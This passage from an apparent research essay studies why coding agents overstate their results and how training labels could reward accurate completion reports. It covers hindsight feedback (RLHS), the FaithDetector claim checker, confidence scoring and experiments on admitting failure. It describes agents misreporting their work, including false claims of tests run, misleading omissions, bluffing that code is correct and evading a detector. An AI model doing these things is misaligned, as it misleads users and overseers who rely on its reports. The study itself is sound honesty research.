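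The 4% in the second row is the share of OpenHands segments with a survival label. At that level, relabeling barely changes the incentive to overstate. Catching half of all failures halves the advantage of overstating if people discover overstated and honestly reported failures equally often. If honest notes lead people to the faults, as in the fourth row, overstating keeps a 36-point advantage, even though outcomes catch half of all failures when the two kinds are equally common.

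The last row shows that if people catch 60% of honestly reported failures, they would have to catch 85% of overstated ones before overstating lost its advantage. The defenders' reply depends on a difference that large, but false assurance can make some failures more visible without raising the catch rate close to 85%.

Relabeling may also leave a penalty on cautious reports of sound work. Suppose sound work is labeled a success 95% of the time when the agent's message is confident and 85% of the time when it is cautious. Reverts and complaints can change a success label to a failure but not the reverse, so the 10-point difference will remain unless the developer also uses favorable outcomes, such as code that survives for months.

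A developer could instead drop every session without a later outcome. That removes the session-end labels from training, but it discards most of the data, and the completion message may affect which sessions get an outcome.

Filling in missing labels with a critic creates a different problem, because the critic can reward an agent for leaving things out of its report. In the programming tasks that Zeng and colleagues studied, about 43% of steps passed when the agent wrote a clean report, compared with about 23% otherwise. A critic trained on those outcomes would reasonably give clean reports a higher chance of success. An agent could then raise its expected label by about 20 percentage points just by not mentioning a gap in its work. If every agent learned to do this, a clean report would no longer help predict whether a step had passed, and the critic would be wrong until its developer retrained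 it.

The probability label L(t) has the same weakness because it depends on the session record, which includes the completion message M. Leaving M out of the critic's input would remove the agent's most direct way to influence the label, but the agent could still make similar claims earlier in the session.

### Why perfect outcome labels don't reward honesty

Suppose every session gets a label that exactly matches W. Failed work then gets 0 whether the agent admits the failure or hides it, and sound work gets 1 whether the agent describes its checks accurately or claims to have run tests that it skipped. These labels remove the reward for overstating but don't penalize it.

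In reinforcement learning, this means that the average training signal for the message is zero. Let π(M | work) be the probability that the model writes message M after doing a given piece of work, and let R(work) be a reward that depends only on the work. The average update to the model through its choice of message is

Σ π(M | work) × R(work) × ∇ log π(M | work) = R(work) × ∇ Σ π(M | work) = 0,

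where the sums run over all possible messages and ∇ log π(M | work) is the change to the weights that makes M more likely. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. Single updates will still push the wording one way or another by chance, and learning to do better work may change how the model writes. But nothing in the reward favors an honest message over a false one about the same work. A model that already overstates its results has no reason to stop.

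Filtered fine-tuning can make overstatement slightly worse. It keeps only successful work, so the training data contains few examples of an agent admitting that it couldn't finish. In Zeng and colleagues' data, clean reports were more common among passed steps than among all steps. Training only on passed steps would therefore raise the share of clean reports in the training data, and the model might then write clean reports for failed work too.

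The selected examples can also contain false claims. The agent that reported 14 pending to-do items instead of 10 had created the new files correctly, so its work could fairly be labeled a success based on the outcome. If reports on sound work contained false or unsupported claims as often as the reports Yang and colleagues sampled, more than a third of the examples in a training set filtered perfectly for successful work would teach the model to make such claims. Yang and colleagues conclude that evidence of successful work doesn't establish that the report is accurate, and that evaluators should score the work and the report separately.

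### RLHS and feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues ran the closest experimental test of the whole argument in *RLHS* (January 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. *RLHS* argues that a person who rates advice right after a conversation is partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and that the advice can distort this prediction. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before the rating.

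Their theory compares two estimates of how well the user will do:

- The foresight value is the average result the user would expect, given what they believe after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the average result predicted by a world model, a model that simulates what happens next, whose beliefs don't depend on what the assistant said.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does, such as which product they buy.

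Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. Suppose the rater compares two interactions after seeing N steps of what followed. Let D be the difference in their total rewards, β how reliably the rater picks the better one, and γ the discount applied to each further step. The function σ converts a score into a probability. The probability that the rater prefers the first interaction then lies between the two values of

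σ(β(D ± γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ))),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. The error term shrinks exponentially as N grows. If each step is a day and the discount is 1% a day, a 90-day window leaves about 40% of the error that would remain with no hindsight, and a full year leaves about 3%. But the theorem assumes that the rater sees what happens during those N steps. It doesn't cover faults that are present throughout the window and that nobody notices.

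The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options with different prices and eight features. The assistant could see the features, some of which were unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were the assistants, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. For each kind of advice, they collected 10,000 training comparisons in which the simulated customer consulted two chatbots and chose the one with better service.

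The experiment varied what the customer knew before choosing. With immediate feedback, the customer had only the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer also learned whether the chosen option met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer received all the outcome information.

The researchers measured the real result with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer chooses nothing and −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest 8K model costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

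The next table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons, while PPO first trains a reward model on them and then uses reinforcement learning. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
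| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings and purchases that usually didn't meet the customer's needs. With hindsight, the ratings were much lower but the purchases were better. The smaller model's simulations, in the last row, were less accurate but still removed most of the harm. This supports the theory that an error in a simulated outcome doesn't reward deception if the assistant's words can't influence the error.

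The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, with 100 using each. Participants consulted the chatbot, decided whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
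| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so ratings collected then would have given a developer no reason to prefer the more honest one. The differences in the other measures are large and statistically significant, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios with replies written in advance, so its 200 participants provide less evidence than 200 separate conversations would.

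The honesty also partly carried over to other tasks. On the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM trustworthiness benchmark, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44. Training on immediate feedback about shopping changed this to 0.43, and training with hindsight raised it to 0.50. This suggests that changing the reward in one setting may reduce false claims elsewhere, but the researchers didn't test reports about code.

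Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight, where the rater sees only part of the outcome, may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive customers about them. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The outcome would confirm that A had adjustable racks, but the customer would never learn about B.

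### Differences between shopping advice and coding sessions

RLHS gives good evidence that asking for feedback after the outcome can remove a strong incentive to deceive. But several features of the experiment make the incentive easier to remove than it would be in coding sessions.

In the simulation, the outcome arrives immediately and is tied to a known conversation. It also comes from a table of product features, so a misleading conversation can't delay or hide it. A coding team might not discover a fault for months, if ever, and may not know which session caused it.

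Honest advice can also leave the developer without an outcome. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. Similarly, a user who reads that an agent's fix is incomplete might not merge it, leaving nothing to revert.

The largest difference is that the shopping assistant produces only a message. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer buys the wrong one and the utility is −1. If it admits that none of the televisions has 8K resolution, the customer can walk away with a utility of 0, so the outcome penalizes the false message. A coding agent has already made its edit when it writes the completion message, and a bad edit gets the same success-or-failure label whatever the message leads people to do with it.

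A developer could make coding-agent training more like RLHS by scoring the consequences of the work instead of only labeling the work. For example, a bad export might score 0 if an honest warning keeps the team from releasing it, and −1 if it reaches a customer after a false assurance. This would penalize false messages that cause harm, if someone discovers the harm and traces it back. It would still miss false claims that don't affect anyone's decision, such as claiming to have run tests on code that happens to work.

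Liang and colleagues also discuss a theory from Lang and colleagues (2024) that fits this last problem better. It covers raters who can't fully observe what an assistant did, and it shows that RLHF could teach the assistant to deceive them. Seeing how the code performs later helps a rater who would otherwise mispredict the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the agent ran a particular test.

RLHS appears to have no independent replication and no published version for coding agents. *Machine Bullshit* comes from the same group, and its main experiments examine the damage done by immediate feedback but don't test a model trained with hindsight. It shows that misleading messages can be literally true. After training on immediate feedback, statements that misled by omission lowered users' true utility by 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training.

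More recent work uses the word "hindsight" differently. *RELACE* (2026) gives a model the final result of a task and measures how that changes the probability of each action the agent took, to estimate which actions deserve credit. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared training with and without hindsight over six updates. On 128 test tasks, the model with hindsight solved 70 and the one without it solved 72, which did not meet the preset criterion of a difference of at least five percentage points. The experiment measured task success, not honesty, and was too small to rule out a useful effect.

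The earlier proposed experiment, which compares training on session-end labels with training on labels revised after 90 days, could also test whether relabeling reduces overstatement. Researchers would add a third copy of the model, trained on labels from a thorough inspection of the same sessions. They would give all three copies tasks that they often fail and compare what share of its failures each copy reports accurately. If the argument for relabeling is right, the copy trained on revised labels should overstate less than the one trained on session-end labels. The third copy would show how much overstatement remains when every label is correct.

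## Labeling the message separately from the work

A label for the work gives an agent no reason to describe that work accurately, so a developer who wants accurate completion messages has to judge the messages too. The developer can give each segment two labels. The first, L(t), is the judgement of the work, which the developer can revise in light of later outcomes. The second, A, is 1 if the session record supports every claim in the completion message and 0 if it doesn't.

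| | Supported message (A = 1) | Unsupported message (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work | The export works. The agent reports that the unit tests pass and that it hasn't run the integration test. | The agent correctly creates four to-do files, but reports 14 pending items instead of 10. |
| Unsound work | A plugin hangs when the real program loads it. The agent has claimed only that it started with a stand-in. | The agent passes 225 tests and reports "Done", but has pushed its work to the wrong repository. |

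The two examples on the right are real cases from Yang and colleagues. The plugin case is real too, but in the actual session the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The researchers suggest a better report that gives the result of the test with the stand-in and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." (OpenCode is the program that loads the plugin.) That wording would have changed A from 0 to 1 without changing any code.

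The "Done" case is harder to classify than the table suggests. The user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository, but the agent had created a new branch in the main one. When the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent eventually pushed its existing merge to the contributor's branch, and the pull request became ready to merge. Developers could therefore label the original work differently, even though the message was wrong in either case. One who only tests the code might call the work sound, but one who checks whether the agent met the request would not.

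The "deployed and healthy" report from earlier also gets A = 0, because the health check had tested the older version and the new build hadn't started. If the new build worked once it started, no revert or complaint would follow and L(t) would stay at 1, so only a separate label for the message would record the error.

### What the session record can settle

A labeler can check a claim like "I ran the tests" against the session's logs, because it is about what happened before the agent wrote its message. "This fixes the crash" is about what will happen when people use the program, so often only later events can test it.

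Because of this difference, the developer can settle the first kind of claim from the logs as soon as the session ends, without an observation window or any attribution. This also works for the many sessions that never receive a later outcome.

In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tasks, a simple program does much of this check by listing the files that neither the agent nor any helper agents opened. A language model then reads the list and the agent's final response, but not the transcript, and decides whether the response falsely claims full coverage, admits the gap or doesn't mention it. The quality of the review does not affect this decision.

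Responses that leave out the gap can mislead the user without containing a false statement, which is a problem for the simple definition of A. A should therefore also be 0 when the message omits something the user needs to know, such as a required part that the agent didn't build. Identifying such omissions takes more judgement than checking a statement against a log.

Many messages combine both kinds of claim. When an agent writes "Done, all tests pass", the log can show which tests ran and passed, but "done" also suggests that the export works. It helps to judge each claim separately. One agent in Yang and colleagues' data reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but it had added only the supporting import for one of them, a button on a chart. A single label for the message would discard the accurate part of that claim.

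A later failure doesn't make a carefully qualified statement false. "Unit tests pass, but I haven't run the integration test" is still true after the integration test fails that night. The failure should lower L(t) and leave A at 1. Similarly, if an agent reports that a program no longer crashes on the file the user supplied, and a different file crashes it a week later, the claim stands because it was about the first file. In their annotations, Yang and colleagues use later evidence only if it concerns the same object, conditions and version as the original claim.

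A good outcome doesn't justify an unsupported claim either. If an agent writes "this fixes the crash" without running the program, and the crash does stop, the claim was true but the agent had no adequate basis for it, so changing A to 1 afterwards would reward a lucky guess.

### Checking messages with FaithDetector

Checking every message against its log by hand would be slow, so Yang and colleagues automated the comparison with FaithDetector, built using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a complete report and the related conversation and tool records that precede it, but not the user's later objections, the agent's admissions or the eventual results. FaithDetector picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the records, and returns a judgement on each with evidence and reasons. The error categories from the researchers' earlier analysis guide these checks. For example, it checks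 whether a test result belongs to the version the report describes.

The researchers tested FaithDetector against their own annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports they had sampled from SWE-chat. A baseline used the same model and records, but its only instruction was a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
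| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the program flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The 95% confidence interval for FaithDetector's advantage in macro-F1 runs from 9.71 to 15.49 percentage points.

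Based on the published percentages, 484 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and wrongly flagged 42 of the 1,872 faithful claims. The baseline caught 289 and wrongly flagged 78. FaithDetector caught an error in one report that the baseline passed, which described a list with "infinite scroll" although the list loaded more items only when the user clicked a button.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had generated package-lock.json. The file hadn't existed before, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nothing in the log confirmed that the file was there afterwards.

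Errors on single claims add up when a developer needs one label for the whole message. The reports contain about six usable claims on average, and FaithDetector flags 2.2% of faithful claims. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a message with six faithful claims is

1 − 0.978^6 ≈ 0.13.

A rule that sets A to 0 after any flag would therefore mislabel about one in eight accurate messages of that length, and a larger share of longer ones. Agents trained on this label might learn to write less. Setting A to the share of supported claims avoids this, but an agent could then offset a serious false claim with several trivial true ones. Weighting claims by how much they matter to the user's decision would be better, though someone has to choose the weights.

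The test has other limits. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations, and their matching of the program's output to those annotations, may contain some of the same errors as the detector. They excluded claims that the records couldn't settle, and the recall figure doesn't cover unfaithful claims that the annotators missed. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories of error. Performance inside companies is untested.

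### Scoring stated confidence against later outcomes

The session record can't show whether a fix will hold, but an agent can say how confident it is. Instead of writing "this fixes the crash", it could write that it is 60% confident the change fixes the crash, and the developer could score that estimate once the outcome is known.

The Brier score does this with the squared difference between the stated probability q and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is p, the average score is

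p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent's choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.6, stating 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625, while stating 0.6 gives 0.24. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score.

This only works if the developer knows the result. Suppose people ever notice only 60% of failures, and the developer counts silence as success. Work with a 0.6 chance of being sound then appears successful with probability

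0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

The agent now gets its best average score by stating a 0.76 chance of success. More generally, if the true chance of success is p and people notice a share d of failures, the agent scores best by stating 1 − d(1 − p). The agent therefore learns to be overconfident when failures are missed, even though the scoring rule is proper. The next table shows the effect when p is 0.6.

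| Share of failures noticed | Best-scoring statement | Average cost of stating 0.6 | Average cost of stating 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.363 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.208 | 0.219 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.176 | 0.075 |

When people notice 60% of failures, an honest agent scores only slightly better than one that always states 0.95 confidence. If they notice fewer than about 56%, the overconfident agent scores better.

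A developer who knows d can reverse the distortion. With d = 0.6, an apparent success rate of 0.76 corresponds to a true rate of 1 − 0.24/0.6 = 0.6. But, as with the noise-corrected loss, using one average value of d for all kinds of work would leave the agent overconfident about code where faults stay hidden. It is safer to score confidence only on a random sample of sessions that people have inspected thoroughly, since few failures would go unnoticed there.

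Another option is to ask for the probability of something the developer can observe, such as a revert within 90 days. If the developer can see every revert, work with no revert on record after 90 days can correctly be labeled as not reverted. The user learns less from such a forecast, however, because unsound code often goes 90 days without being reverted.

### Combining the two labels in training

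In filtered fine-tuning, a developer can apply each label to the text it concerns. They can train the model on sound edits while leaving out a false message about them, or train it on an accurate report of failure while leaving out the failed edits. Those reports give the model examples of admitting failure, which filtering for successful work would remove.

For reinforcement learning, it matters whether the developer multiplies the labels or adds them to get the reward. In the table, sound work counts as 1, and the last column adds half a point for an accurate message.

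| Work and message | L × A | L + 0.5A |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, accurate | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sound, inaccurate | 0 | 1 |
| Unsound, accurate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unsound, inaccurate | 0 | 0 |

If the two scores are multiplied, failed work earns nothing whatever the agent writes, so the agent has no incentive to admit a failure. Adding them gives an accurate message the same bonus whether the work succeeded or failed, which rewards honesty without giving the agent a reason to fail on purpose.

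### Experiments that reward accurate reports

The closest experiment to this scheme was part of GPT-5's training. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access, and others required tools that OpenAI had disabled. In tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive responses on 17% of the coding tasks, compared with 47% for the older o3. When the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3.

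The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The developers also built the obstacles into the coding tasks, so they knew which answer to reward, but nobody knows that when an ordinary session contains a hidden bug. Still, the results suggest that developers can train for honest admissions directly, without waiting for later outcomes.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward for stated confidence. Their model answers a question, states a probability q that the answer is right, and receives

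reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. They prove that for any given answer, the average reward is highest when q equals the chance p that the answer is right. At that point the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This second property doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. An agent trained that way could learn to fail on purpose.

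The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. Every question in these experiments had a reference answer, which avoided the problem of missed failures.

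When training doesn't reward the message, whether it is honest can depend largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. Depending on the run, the model solved 34.0% to 49.0% of the puzzles but admitted 25.7% to 90.3% of its failures. In one test, ten runs that continued from the same halfway point ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. Some other model families didn't vary as much, and the researchers can't say how common the effect is in deployed systems.

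In separate experiments on code, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions directly could increase or restore them, but only while the model still produced some. Reinforcement learning can't reward a response that never appears. A developer should therefore reward accurate messages from the start of training, rather than try to restore them after many rounds of rewarding only the work.

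The size of the reward also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether short programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward b, because that answer went unchecked. Answering "buggy" earned a reward r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, a false "correct" therefore earned b for certain, while an honest attempt earned r with probability p, the chance that the model found a failing input. Honesty should earn more on average if pr is greater than b. For one model p was 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b.

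In their experiments, most runs that started well below this threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly every item, and no run that started above it did. But when pr was three times b, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. When pr was twice b, they did about as well on correct programs as before training. A developer who rewards admitting faults too heavily may get an agent that reports faults in sound work.

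The reward for "correct" in this experiment resembles treating silence as success, because both reward the agent for every bug the checks miss. The experiment used small models and short programs, so the exact ratios probably won't carry over to coding agents.

Yang and colleagues suggest that FaithDetector could be used in training, with feedback that names the unsupported claim, explains the discrepancy and points to the record that settles it. They warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out, and that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. For example, an agent might write "improved export handling", which contains almost nothing to check. A developer could catch this by having people regularly annotate a fresh sample of messages and comparing the error rate they find with the detector's. Yang and colleagues haven't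 tested whether training on such feedback makes reports more accurate or slows the agent's progress on its tasks.
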